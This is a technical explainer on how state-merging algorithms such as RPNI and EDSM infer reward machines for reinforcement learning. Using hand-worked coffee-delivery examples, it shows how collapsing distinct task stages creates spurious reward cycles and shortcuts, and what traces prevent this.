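# Reward cycles created when state merging collapses distinct stages of a task

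## Reward machines and how state merging infers them

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. After reading each event, such as "coffee picked up", the machine outputs a number, the reward, and moves to its next state. An engineer can write a reward machine by hand, or an algorithm can infer one from recorded episodes. One old and fast family of algorithms uses state merging. These algorithms build a large machine that reproduces the records exactly, then merge states when the records contain no evidence that they differ.

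State merging sometimes joins states that belong to different stages of the task. The inferred machine may then give reward for the same step repeatedly, or for a late step even though the agent skipped the early ones.

### Rewards that depend on history

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that a reward depends only on the current state of the environment, the agent's action and the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that picks up coffee on one square of a small office grid and delivers it to another. The agent earns 1 for reaching the delivery square if it has already picked up coffee, and 0 otherwise. It stands on the same square in both cases, so it cannot predict the reward from its position alone.

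*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as having enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markovian one. The agent tracks the machine's state u alongside the environment's state s and learns what to do for each pair (s, u), as *RM-VLM* (2026) explains. Ordinary learning algorithms work again on these pairs.

### The coffee machine

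Formally, a reward machine consists of

- a finite set U of states, one of which, u₀, is the initial state;
- a finite set E of events;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(u, e) for each state u and event e;
- a reward function ρ, which gives the number ρ(u, e) that the machine outputs on that transition.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this definition. It treats a reward machine as a special case of a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine with an output on every transition. Its machines read the whole set of facts that hold at a time step, whereas one event at a time is enough here. Other papers attach the reward slightly differently. *RM-VLM* attaches it to the pair of old and new state, and the general form in Toro Icarte and colleagues outputs a function of the environment's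 state and the action. The example below fits all of these definitions.

A trace lists the events of one episode in order, then the reward that came with each. In the trace (c, o; 0, 1), the agent fetched coffee and received no reward, then visited the office and received a reward of 1.

The task "fetch coffee (c), then visit the office (o)" gives a reward of 1 only once. The correct machine for it has three states.

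- "No coffee" is the initial state. Event c leads to "has coffee" and pays 0. Event o leads back to "no coffee" and pays 0.
- From "has coffee", event o leads to "already paid" and pays 1. A second c changes nothing and pays 0.
- From "already paid", both events lead back to the same state and pay 0, for ever.

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the episode ends at delivery, so two states and a terminal state are enough. Here the agent continues after delivery, so the third state has to record that the agent has already received the reward.

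The machine has three states because the task has three stages, where a stage is a point of progress after which the same future events earn the same rewards. Xu and colleagues define two states as equivalent when every event sequence earns the same rewards from both. If two states are not equivalent, at least one event sequence, called a distinguishing continuation, earns different rewards from each. A single office visit distinguishes "has coffee" from the other two states because it earns 1 from "has coffee" and 0 from the others. No single event distinguishes "no coffee" from "already paid", since c and o each earn 0 from both. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them is (c, o), which earns (0, 1) from "no coffee" and (0, 0) from "already paid".

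Finite memory also limits what reward machines can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that one state is enough for any Markovian reward, and that several states can handle any reward that depends on history through a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition). Reward machines cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of past visits.

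### From traces to a prefix tree

Xu and colleagues argue that in many practical situations nobody can give the agent a complete reward machine, because the structure of the task is implicit, so the machine has to be inferred from traces. The natural goal is the smallest machine that reproduces all the traces, but deciding whether a consistent machine with at most k states exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Xu and colleagues first use a solver for logical formulas to find the smallest machine, and for larger problems they switch to a version of RPNI.

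José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) in 1992 to learn from strings labelled as valid or invalid, and later work extended it to Mealy machines (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025, *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*). For reward machines, rewards replace these labels. Each trace is fairly informative because it includes a reward for every event, rather than a single label at the end.

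The following hand-worked example uses three invented traces of the coffee task and comes from no published experiment:

- (o, c, o; 0, 0, 1)
- (c, c, o, o, c, o; 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- (c, o, c, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

RPNI begins by building a prefix tree, a tree-shaped machine with one state for each recorded beginning of a trace, including the empty beginning, which is the root. Traces that start alike share states until they differ. The second and third traces both start with c, so they share the state after that event and split there. If we name each state by the events that lead to it, the tree has 14 states: the root, then c, o, cc, co, oc, and so on down to ccooco. The tree reproduces the three traces exactly but gives no output for any sequence that departs from them. For instance, no recorded episode starts with two office visits in a row, so state o has no transition for a second o.

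### Merging, folding and checking

The algorithm then tries to shrink the tree. It colours the states to limit the number of pairs it has to consider. Red states are those it has found to differ from one another, and at the start only the root is red. Blue states are the non-red states one event away from a red state, and these are the candidates for merging. All other states are white and are not yet considered. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a common order for the candidates, with shorter beginnings first and alphabetical order among those of equal length.

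Each round then goes as follows.

1. Take the first blue state and pair it with the first red state.
2. Merge the two. The joint state has all the incoming and outgoing transitions of both.
3. Fold. If the joint state now has two transitions for the same event, the machine is no longer deterministic, so merge the two target states as well. Repeat until no event leads to two places.
4. Check. Wherever two merged states both have a recorded reward for the same event, those rewards must agree.
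5. If they all agree, keep the merge. If a single pair disagrees, undo everything, including the merges that folding forced, and try the next red state. A blue state that conflicts with every red state turns red itself.

The run ends when no blue state is left. On the three coffee traces it looks like this:

| Blue state | Red state | What merging and folding bring together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
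| c | root | o pays 1 from c, 0 from the root | undo; c turns red |
| o | root | oc joins c, oco joins co; rewards agree | keep |
| cc | root | o pays 1 from cc, 0 from the root | undo |
| cc | c | cco joins co; no conflict | keep |
| co | root | coc and then cocc join c; o pays 0 from cocc, 1 from c | undo |
| co | c | o pays 0 from co, 1 from c | undo; co turns red |
| coc | root, then c | cocc joins c; o pays 0 from cocc, 1 from c | undo both |
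| coc | co | cocc joins co; rewards agree | keep |
| ccoo | root, then c | ccooc joins c; o pays 0 from ccooc, 1 from c | undo both |
| ccoo | co | ccooc and ccooco join co; rewards agree | keep |

The algorithm attempts twelve merges and keeps four. Together with the merges they force, these reduce the tree from 14 states to 3. The remaining states are the root, c and co, and their transitions are exactly those of "no coffee", "has coffee" and "already paid". Every state here has a transition for both events. When transitions are still missing at the end, the version by Xu and colleagues sends them to an extra state with a fixed but arbitrary reward.

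When the algorithm pairs co with the root, the two states look alike at first because both give a reward of 0 for either event. They are "already paid" and "no coffee", the two stages that no single event can separate. The conflict appears only when folding follows two further coffee pickups down the tree and reaches an office visit that gave a reward of 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

The order of merges also matters, even when the traces are the same. If the algorithm had taken co before cc, state co would have had no recorded office visit of its own, so pairing it with c would have produced no conflict. The algorithm would then have merged "already paid" into "has coffee", the kind of mistake that can put a reward on a loop. In the order shown, merging cc into c first gave co an unrewarded office visit from the second trace, and that visit blocks the mistake.

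### EDSM and k-tails

Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, count this sensitivity as a limitation of RPNI because the algorithm leaves open some choices that can affect the quality of the final machine. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which Kevin Lang and colleagues introduced in 1998, addresses this problem. It follows the same red-blue scheme, but where RPNI accepts the first merge that passes the check, EDSM scores the possible merges and carries out the one with the most evidence behind it. In AALpy, the open-source library that von Berg and Aichernig extend, the score is the number of compatibility checks a merge triggers. In the coffee example, merging o into the root brings three pairs of states together, so it scores 3.

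The score is only as reliable as the records it draws on. After that first merge, joining cc to c and joining co to c both score 2, although only the first is correct, so the order of the states has to break the tie. Such ties matter less with thousands of traces. EDSM won the Abbadingo competition in learning finite automata from examples and remains a standard choice.

The k-tails algorithm of Biermann and Feldman (1972) uses a different test. *Efficient Induction of Finite State Automata* (2013) describes it as merging two states when exactly the same sequences of up to k events can follow them. For a reward machine, the comparison would include the rewards. Muškardin and Burgstaller note that the result may not be deterministic, because the test ignores everything beyond k events. *Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) finds that a small k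 produces spurious merges and a large k produces too few merges. In the coffee task, k = 1 would merge "no coffee" with "already paid", while k = 2 is enough to separate them.

### Why anyone merges at all

Merging is used despite these risks because the prefix tree, though it never contradicts the data, is useless for almost any unrecorded episode. An agent that visits the office twice before it finds the coffee has left the example tree after two steps, and after that the tree contains no reward to learn from. The merged machine gives a reward for every sequence of c and o, of any length. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) describes the procedure as greedy minimisation in the spirit of Occam's razor, which means preferring a small machine among those that fit the records and trusting it on other episodes.

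Merging generalises mainly by creating loops. Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, point out that a prefix tree has no cycles and therefore covers only a finite set of sequences, while merging can create cycles and so cover infinitely many. In the coffee machine, the loop at "no coffee" exists because RPNI merged state o into the root. This loop is correct, because visiting the office without coffee changes nothing, however often it happens. Some tasks need loops that give reward. If the task required a fresh cup after every delivery, the correct machine would return to "no coffee" after each reward, and no prefix tree could represent that for episodes of unlimited length. Merging is the only step in the procedure that can produce such a loop, so an algorithm that forbade cycles would get these tasks wrong.

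The same effect appears in current work on AI agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build prefix trees from the logs of language-model agents and merge all states that share the same last activity, a much blunter rule than RPNI's. They do this to describe and monitor behaviour, and the merging doesn't use rewards. When an agent searches, edits and searches again, the two search states sit at different depths of the tree, and merging them creates a cycle from search to edit and back. On twelve public datasets, the merged machines have between 7 and 43 states and can follow logs that were not in the training data. Cho and colleagues attribute this ability to over-approximation, meaning that the merged machine accepts every sequence the tree accepts and some that nobody observed.

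State merging is also fast. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adapted RPNI to reward machines and compared it with two methods based on hidden Markov models and integer linear programming. On a 4×4 grid with four task phases, their method took 3.9 seconds, while the others took more than 6,000 and about 5,500 seconds. On a 5×5 grid, it took 56.1 seconds and both other methods timed out. The inferred machines can also be good enough to train agents on. Xu and colleagues used an existing RPNI implementation on four office tasks, including coffee delivery, and re-inferred the machine whenever new traces contradicted it. Their agents reached optimal behaviour within 150,000 training steps, while two methods without a reward machine reached 60% of the optimal reward in 200,000.

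### Missing evidence counts as permission

The check in step 4 has a property that is easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues state the condition precisely. Translated to events, it says that two states u and v are compatible if and only if

ρ(u, e) = ρ(v, e) for every event e that has a recorded reward in both u and v.

The condition covers only events that both states have in common. If they have none, it holds automatically. In the run above, when the algorithm merged cc into c, folding forced cco and co together. The records contained only an office visit after cco and only a coffee pickup after co, so the pair passed without any comparison. The merge was correct, since both states mean "already paid", but the traces did not yet contain evidence of this.

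So only a conflict in the data rules out a merge, and a merge needs no supporting evidence to be allowed. RPNI treats a pair of states that have behaved alike a hundred times the same as a pair about which the data contain nothing. EDSM ranks the first pair higher, which helps while better merges are available, but once they run out it may still carry out the poorly supported ones. In *Human in the Loop*, Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer (2017) sampled 1,000 sequences from a known Mealy machine and ran an evidence-driven algorithm on them. The algorithm produced the wrong machine after making two merges with a score of 0, meaning that the data neither contradicted nor supported them. When they excluded merges with such low scores, the algorithm recovered the original machine.

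The guarantees for RPNI take the same form. It returns the correct machine if the traces form a characteristic sample, one rich enough to rule out every wrong merge. Wu and colleagues add that in practice a less complete sample is enough, provided it contains the evidence to block the wrong merges the algorithm actually tries. Without that evidence, replaying the traces cannot reveal a wrong merge, because RPNI keeps only merges that pass the check and its final machine therefore reproduces every trace in the sample.

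## How merging two stages creates a loop or a shortcut

A wrong merge doesn't change how the machine handles recorded episodes, so its effects appear only on unrecorded event sequences. It can produce a reward cycle, a closed path in the machine whose rewards add up to more than zero. Such a cycle is spurious if the true task does not reward repeating it. A wrong merge can also produce a shortcut, a path that reaches a later stage without the events the task requires first. The two often occur together because they result from the same property of merged states.

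The coffee examples below use invented traces and hand calculation.

### What a merged state takes over

A merged state keeps every transition into and out of the states it joins. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) gives a formal definition.

Let u be a state from an early stage and v a state from a later one. In the records, the past of u is followed by the future of u, and the past of v by the future of v. After the merge, the machine also allows the past of u to be followed by the future of v, and the past of v by the future of u.

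- The past of v can come before the future of u. The agent has already completed some steps, and the machine lets it go through them again, which makes a loop.
- The past of u can come before the future of v. The agent has not completed the steps yet, but the machine treats them as done, which makes a shortcut.

If u and v belong to the same stage, both combinations earn the correct rewards, which is how merging generalises. If they belong to different stages, some continuation earns different rewards after u than after v. The merged state can give only one sequence of rewards for that continuation, so the machine is wrong after at least one of u and v.

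### Merging a state with its ancestor

Suppose v lies below u in the prefix tree, and the event sequence w leads from u to v with rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Once u and v are one state, w leads from that state back to itself. The rewards along the way do not change, because the algorithm keeps a merge only if all overlapping rewards agree. One round of the loop therefore pays

R(w) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

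and k rounds pay k · R(w). A single pass through w in a single episode is enough to create the loop.

The check can prevent this only if some episode continued after v. If that episode went through w again and earned less the second time, folding places the second pass on top of the first and finds the conflict. If every episode that reached v stopped there, the algorithm has nothing to compare.

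When u is the direct parent of v, w is a single event and the result is a self-loop. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes the smallest case. Its machines accept or reject whole histories, and accepting a history means that it ended in a reward. In this case, the machine accepts the empty history, while the history "a" has no label because no record shows whether it earned a reward. Merging the states reached by these two histories makes event a lead from the merged state back to itself. If the tree also contains "aa", its state must be merged too, and so on down the chain. The merged state accepts, so the machine now treats a, aa, aaa and every longer repetition as rewarded, even though "a" had no label.

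A reward machine attaches rewards to transitions, so when merging turns a step into a self-loop, the loop keeps that step's reward. The self-loop for office visits at "no coffee" has a reward of 0 and does no harm. If the step's reward were 1, the agent would receive 1 each time it repeated the loop.

Some designers create such loops deliberately. Schlimmer and Hermens, in *Software Agents*, built a note-taking program that infers the format of a user's notes with a state-merging algorithm. They added a rule that merges certain states with their direct successors, so that the machine would generalise how many times a word may appear in a row. This rule suits notes about fabric patterns, where an extra word does no harm, but it would be a poor rule for steps that earn rewards.

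Folding can make a parent merge combine many more states than the original two. In an example by von Berg and Aichernig, the tree has six states and three traces, two of which begin with a run of the input x. Merging the root with the state after one x forces the states after two and three x's to join them. It also merges the two states that follow the input y, so only two states remain. In a variant of the example, changing only the output for y after two x's is enough to block the merge, even though that output is two steps below the states being merged.

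Tasks that require counting are especially vulnerable to this. One of Gaon and Brafman's test tasks has several levers and gives a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. If the records contain only a successful episode, merging the root with the state after one pull puts lever 1 on a self-loop, and folding then merges in the states after two, three and four pulls. The merged state keeps the transition that followed four pulls, so pulling lever 3 gives the reward immediately. The self-loop gives no reward itself, but it removes the count and so creates a shortcut. An episode in which lever 3 followed fewer than four pulls and gave no reward would have blocked the merge. In their experiments, EDSM often produced intermediate machines that had too many states or captured the reward incorrectly, and the agent's average reward was lower while it used them.

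### Merging states on different branches

Merging states on different branches of the tree gives one stage an additional entrance. It does not directly close a loop, because there is no path between the states. If the entrance is wrong, the agent can reach the stage by a route that the task does not reward.

Suppose the office contains a decoration. Once the agent breaks it (event d), the agent can earn nothing more. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, use office tasks with such decorations, although in their version breaking one ends the episode. Here the agent carries on, and the records contain three traces:

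- (c, o; 0, 1)
- (o; 0)
- (d, c, o; 0, 0, 0)

RPNI first finds that an office visit gives a reward of 1 from c but 0 from the root, so the two states conflict and c turns red. It then tries to merge d into the root. Folding joins dc to c, but an office visit gives a reward of 0 after dc and 1 after c, so RPNI undoes the merge. Next it tries to merge d with c. The only recorded event after c is an office visit, and the only one after d is a coffee pickup. Because the two states share no recorded event, RPNI finds no conflict and keeps the merge.

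"Has coffee" and "decoration broken" are now the same state. In the finished machine, breaking the decoration and then visiting the office without coffee gives a reward of 1. The true task gives a reward of 0 for this sequence and for everything that follows it.

A merge across branches can also let the agent return to a stage it has left. Consider the traces (c, o; 0, 1) and (o, c; 0, 0). Merging oc into c is correct because in both cases the agent has coffee and has not been rewarded. Merging co into o is wrong because it treats "already rewarded" and "no coffee" as the same state, but the check passes because co has no recorded future. After both merges, the agent can get coffee after the rewarded office visit and return to "has coffee", so each further round of coffee and office gives a reward of 1.

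Neither episode contains this cycle, because its rewarded step comes from one episode and its coffee pickup after an office visit comes from the other. Searching individual episodes for repeated rewards would therefore miss some of the reward cycles that merging creates. The formula for ancestors still applies, but to the machine as it is when the merge happens. Once oc merges with c, a path leads from o through c to co, so o becomes an ancestor of co even though the two started on separate branches.

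### One trace gives one state

The shortest useful record of the coffee task is the single trace (c, o; 0, 1). Its prefix tree is a chain of three states, namely the root, c and co. RPNI makes two merges.

1. It pairs c with the root. The root has a recorded coffee pickup and c has a recorded office visit, so the two have no event in common and the merge passes. Coffee now leads from the merged state back to itself and pays 0.
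2. It pairs co with the merged state. No episode continues after co, so this merge passes as well. The office visit now also leads back to the same state, and it pays 1.

The resulting machine has one state, which gives a reward of 0 for every coffee pickup and 1 for every office visit. The first merge made the coffee unnecessary, because whatever could follow "has coffee" can now also follow "no coffee". The second merge made the reward repeatable. An agent that relies on this machine can ignore the coffee and visit the office repeatedly.

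Gaon and Brafman note that any wrong merge can change the final machine dramatically, and that the earliest ones have the largest effect. In this run, once c has merged into the root, the root is the only red state, so co can't merge with any other. EDSM would return the same machine, since there is only one merge to score at each step.

The machine can also collapse when the traces are longer. If each event carries the same reward every time it occurs in the records, no merge can produce conflicting rewards, so every merge passes and RPNI ends with one state. A thousand successful deliveries that all follow "coffee, then office, then stop" provide no more evidence against a merge than one delivery does.

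Wu and colleagues make this an explicit rule. Before inferring a machine, they remove every input that always produces the same output, because it cannot help to tell states apart. Afterwards they restore it with that output in every state. On a 25×25 grid with 10,000 traces, inference took about seven times longer without this rule. Applied to the single coffee trace, however, the rule would fix the reward for an office visit at 1 in every state before any merging began. The rule is safe only if the traces show the input in every stage where its reward could differ.

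Learning from labelled strings has the same weakness. The 2025 paper *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* describes the classical form of RPNI, which builds its tree from valid strings and uses invalid ones to reject merges. Without invalid strings, no merge can be rejected, and the algorithm ends with one state that accepts everything. In the coffee task, an office visit that earns 0 serves the same purpose as an invalid string.

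*DeepSynth* (2019) reports this collapse on real task data. It describes a method that builds automata from an agent's exploration traces, and compares it with a state-merging tool called MINT. MINT was faster, but depending on its settings, it produced automata that were either too large or over-generalised, in extreme cases with a single state. For one task, the smallest model that best fitted the traces had 49 states.

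The shortcut also appears without state merging. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020) use a logic-based learner that searches for the smallest automaton consistent with the traces. In one of their office grids, the agent never reaches the office without having seen the coffee first, and the automaton learned from this grid alone requires only reaching the office. Their office experiments prohibit cycles and end an episode when the agent reaches the goal, so the automaton has no loop to repeat, but this does not prevent the shortcut. Leaving out the coffee is harmless on the original grid, because the agent has to pass it anyway, but the same automaton would be wrong on a grid with a direct route to the office.

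### A second trace restores the coffee but not the ending

We can show the algorithm that coffee matters by adding an episode in which the agent goes straight to the office and earns nothing. The records are now (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0), and the tree has four states: the root, c, o and co.

| Blue state | Red state | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | root | o pays 1 from c, 0 from the root | undo; c turns red |
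| o | root | o has no recorded future | keep |
| co | root | co has no recorded future | keep |

The new trace blocks the merge that caused the shortcut. Only coffee leads from the root to c, and an office visit earns a reward only from c. Merging o into the root is also correct.

The last merge is the mistake. State co means that the reward has already been given, but no episode shows what happens there, and RPNI merges it into "no coffee". The machine therefore returns to the start after giving the reward and can give it again for the next round of coffee and office. The event sequence w = (c, o) has a recorded reward of 0 + 1 = 1, so k rounds give a total reward of k.

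The machine has no transition for a second coffee pickup from "has coffee", because neither trace contains one. The algorithm adds this transition at the end, but the loop does not use it, so the loop remains wherever the transition leads.

The total rewards of the machines compare as follows.

| Event sequence | True task | Machine from one trace | Machine from two traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | 1 | 0 |
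| c, o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c, o, o | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c, o, c, o | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ten rounds of c, o | 1 | 10 | 10 |

On short sequences, the second machine looks much better than the first. It correctly handles an office visit without coffee and a second visit after the delivery. The error appears only when the agent fetches coffee again after delivering the first cup, which takes four events.

The order of merging decides which loop the machine gets. If the algorithm had tried c before the root as a partner for co, that merge would also have passed. The office visit would then be a self-loop on "has coffee", and after one coffee pickup the agent could earn 1 for every office visit without fetching another cup. EDSM doesn't resolve this choice either. Once c is red, o and co can each merge into the root or c, and EDSM gives all four merges the same score because each brings only one pair of states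 together. Only the merge of o into the root is correct. co should turn red instead, but it has no recorded future and so cannot conflict with any state.

The two-state machine can be correct for a different task. Gaon and Brafman open their paper with a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has requested one and has not yet received it. If c stands for the request and o for the delivery, the same two traces fit this task too. A delivery after a request earns 1, and a delivery without a request earns 0. Returning to the start after each reward is correct here because each new request calls for a new coffee. The same traces therefore lead to the same machine for both tasks, and whether its reward cycle is spurious depends on a fact about the task that the traces do not contain.

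Their robot experiments include a similar pair of tasks. In one, once the robot has cleaned all the stains, it earns a reward for every fruit it picks up. In the other, only the first fruit counts, and the reward comes three steps later. Apart from the delay, an episode that ends after the first reward looks the same in both tasks. The first task needs a transition that gives the reward again, while the second needs a state that records that the reward has already been given.

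### Every two-state machine has a reward cycle

A solver that examined every possible machine and returned the smallest consistent one would also produce a reward cycle from these two traces, so the problem is not specific to RPNI, which takes the first merge that passes. A short proof shows that no two-state machine can avoid such a cycle.

Call the initial state A and the other state B.

1. The trace (o; 0) requires that an office visit from A pays 0, so ρ(A, o) = 0.
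2. The trace (c, o; 0, 1) requires that coffee from A pays 0 and that the office visit after it pays 1. If coffee led from A back to A, that office visit would pay ρ(A, o), which is 0. So coffee must lead to B, and ρ(B, o) = 1.
3. The paid office visit from B has to end in B or in A. If it ends in B, it is a self-loop that pays 1 each time. If it ends in A, then coffee followed by an office visit leads from A back to A and pays 0 + 1 = 1.

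Both possibilities contain a reward cycle, which completes the proof.

The two traces leave three transitions open: where the rewarded office visit leads, where the unrewarded one leads, and where a second coffee pickup leads from B. Each has two possible targets, so there are eight ways to connect the two states, and all eight have a reward cycle. A machine with a single state cannot fit the traces, since it would have to give a reward of both 0 and 1 for an office visit, so two states is the minimum. The correct machine also reproduces both traces, but it needs a third state for when the reward has already been given, so a search for the smallest machine will never return it.

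Better search therefore cannot remove the loop as long as the records stay the same. Xu and colleagues' basic method must return the smallest machine consistent with the records. They describe this requirement as crucial to their proof that the agent's behaviour eventually becomes optimal. The proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring, so that later episodes contradict the wrong machines and force new ones. Until then, keeping the machine small can require a loop that the task does not have. Their faster version, which uses RPNI, lacks the guarantee of eventual optimality.

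The argument extends to longer tasks. Suppose the rewarded path passes through k states before the reward, only its last step is rewarded, and the records contain enough evidence to keep these k states apart. In any consistent machine with exactly k states, the rewarded step has to end in one of them. The rest of the recorded path then leads from that state to the rewarded step again, forming a cycle that yields the full reward. One of the tasks used by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues is to visit four locations A, B, C and D in order. If the task continued after the last visit, a four-state machine for it would give the reward again for visiting D alone, C then D, B then C then D, or all four in order, depending on where the rewarded step leads.

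If no episode continues beyond the payment, a smallest consistent machine has no separate state for "already paid". Any consistent machine with such a state can be made smaller by redirecting the paid step to another state and deleting the one for "already paid". The new machine still reproduces every trace, because no trace continues beyond the payment.

A reward cycle is avoidable, however, if the machine needs some other state from which the agent can earn nothing more. "Decoration broken" can be that state if there are enough traces to keep it separate from "no coffee" and "has coffee". The rewarded delivery can then lead to it, which happens to give the right rewards because the agent earns 0 after either delivering the coffee or breaking the decoration. But a machine of the same size that returns to the start after the delivery fits the traces equally well, and RPNI tries the start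 first. At least one trace must continue after the delivery to rule out the return to the start.

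## Why the histories that would prevent the merge are missing

A trace that continues after the delivery rules out the merge that returns the machine to its start, but it may still allow another wrong merge. Learning the correct machine requires a small set of specific traces, which the usual ways of collecting episodes tend to leave out. The coffee traces below are again invented, and the calculations are done by hand.

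### One more trace can make the loop more lucrative

The machine inferred from (c, o; 0, 1) and (o; 0) predicts rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 for two rounds of coffee and office. Suppose the agent tries two rounds and records (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0). This trace is a counterexample because its last reward is 0 instead of the predicted 1. RPNI then starts again with all three traces, which form a tree of six states.

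| Blue state | Red state | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | root | o pays 1 from c, 0 from the root | undo; c turns red |
| o | root | o has no recorded future | keep |
| co | root | coc joins c; o pays 0 from coc, 1 from c | undo |
| co | c | no recorded event in common | keep |
| coc | root | o pays 0 from both | keep |

With the new trace, "already paid" can no longer merge into "no coffee", so RPNI tries merging it into "has coffee". The only event recorded after the delivery is a coffee pickup, and the only event recorded from "has coffee" is an office visit. The two states have no recorded event in common to compare, so the merge is accepted. The rewarded office visit becomes a self-loop. After one coffee pickup, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every office visit until it picks up another coffee, which returns the machine to "no coffee".

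| Event sequence | True task | Machine from two traces | Machine from three traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, o, c, o | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c, o, o | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ten rounds of c, o | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| c, then 19 office visits | 1 | 1 | 19 |

The new loop gives a reward of 1 for every event, whereas the old loop gave 1 for every two events. The third trace also causes an error in the opposite direction, where the new machine gives no reward for (c, c, o), which should earn 1.

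An exact search for the smallest machine would do no better. Eight two-state machines fit the first two traces. The third trace excludes six of them, and in the other two the rewarded office visit is a self-loop. If the agent then records (c, o, o; 0, 1, 0), RPNI finds a third state, which gives the machine the right number of states. But both events after the reward lead back to the start, so there is still a reward cycle in which the agent can earn 1 for every repetition of (c, o, o).

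### What a sufficient set of traces contains

RPNI's guarantee requires a characteristic sample. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) defines this term for Moore machines, whose outputs belong to states instead of transitions. The definition carries over to reward machines as follows.

Each state of the correct machine has a shortest event sequence that reaches it. For the coffee task, these are the empty sequence, c and co. A second list contains the empty sequence and every extension of a shortest sequence by one event, which are c, o, cc, co, coc and coo. The traces form a characteristic sample if they meet two conditions.

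1. Every listed sequence is the beginning of some trace. The traces then use every transition of the machine at least once.
2. Whenever a shortest sequence u and a listed sequence v lead to different states, the traces contain both u and v followed by the shortest continuation that distinguishes those states.

The second condition prevents wrong merges. Giantamidis and Tripakis illustrate it with a four-state machine in which two states have the same output. Five traces cover all its transitions but end too early to distinguish these two states, so the algorithm returns a wrong machine. Extending four of the traces by one input each is enough to get the correct machine.

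Characteristic samples can be small, since the number of traces grows at most with the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of events. Adding or lengthening traces never spoils a characteristic sample. A sample that is not yet characteristic has no such assurance, as the third coffee trace showed. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that RPNI must try merges from the root towards the leaves to converge, and Giantamidis and Tripakis point out that EDSM lacks RPNI's guarantee of eventually finding the correct machine.

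Wu and colleagues use a related condition for their version of RPNI, which they call structure completeness. It has three parts:

- **State coverage:** the traces visit every state of the correct machine.
- **Transition coverage:** the traces use every transition.
- **Conflict convergence:** whenever two recorded beginnings lead to different states, the traces contain evidence that these states give different outputs.

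Conflict convergence is very demanding because it applies to all recorded beginnings, whereas a characteristic sample needs evidence only for selected ones. Read literally, no finite set of coffee traces can satisfy it, since the longest trace always ends in a state with no recorded future. Wu and colleagues call their condition sufficient but not necessary, and the coffee task shows how much less can be enough. RPNI returns the correct three-state machine from these six traces:

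| Trace | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| (o; 0) | An office visit without coffee earns nothing |
| (c, c, o; 0, 0, 1) | A second coffee pickup before the delivery changes nothing |
| (c, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) | A second delivery earns nothing |
| (c, o, o, o; 0, 1, 0, 0) | Further office visits earn nothing |
| (c, o, c, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | The task is still over after another coffee pickup |
| (c, o, o, c, o; 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | The task is still over after another office visit |

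These traces do not quite form a characteristic sample, which would require seven traces, with (o, o; 0, 0) and (o, c, o; 0, 0, 1) in place of (o; 0). The additional evidence would distinguish the state after a fruitless office visit from "has coffee" and "already paid". This evidence is unnecessary for RPNI because it first tries to merge that state into the root, which is the correct merge.

RPNI still finds the correct machine without two of the six traces, (c, o, c, o) and (c, o, o, o), because folding leads it to the unrewarded office visits at the end of the two longest traces. But this works only because of the order in which RPNI tries the merges. Someone who collects episodes without knowing the correct machine can't tell which traces they can leave out.

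### Episodes that end at the reward

Four of the six traces continue past the first nonzero reward. If episodes end at that reward, all four shrink to (c, o; 0, 1), and RPNI merges "already paid" into "no coffee" again. More episodes don't prevent the merge, even if they cover every possible sequence of events up to that reward.

Episodes commonly end at the goal, as they do in Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' office tasks. In Gaon and Brafman's robot experiments, a trial ends after 60 steps, or earlier if the robot has cleaned both stains and put the fruit in the basket. The robot can earn a reward for picking up a fruit before the trial ends, so a trace can include what happens after that reward, but it cannot include what happens after the whole task is complete.

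Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by running every episode for a fixed number of steps. The proof that their method, JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), finds the right machine requires episodes of at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A|+1) − 1 steps,

where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the correct machine. For 10 environment states and 3 machine states this is 2¹¹ · 4 − 1 = 8,191 steps.

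If the inferred machine is wrong about any possible event sequence, the bound limits how long the shortest such sequence can be.

1. Turn each of the two reward machines, the correct one and the inferred one, into an automaton that accepts exactly the pairs of events and rewards the machine can produce. This adds one state to each.
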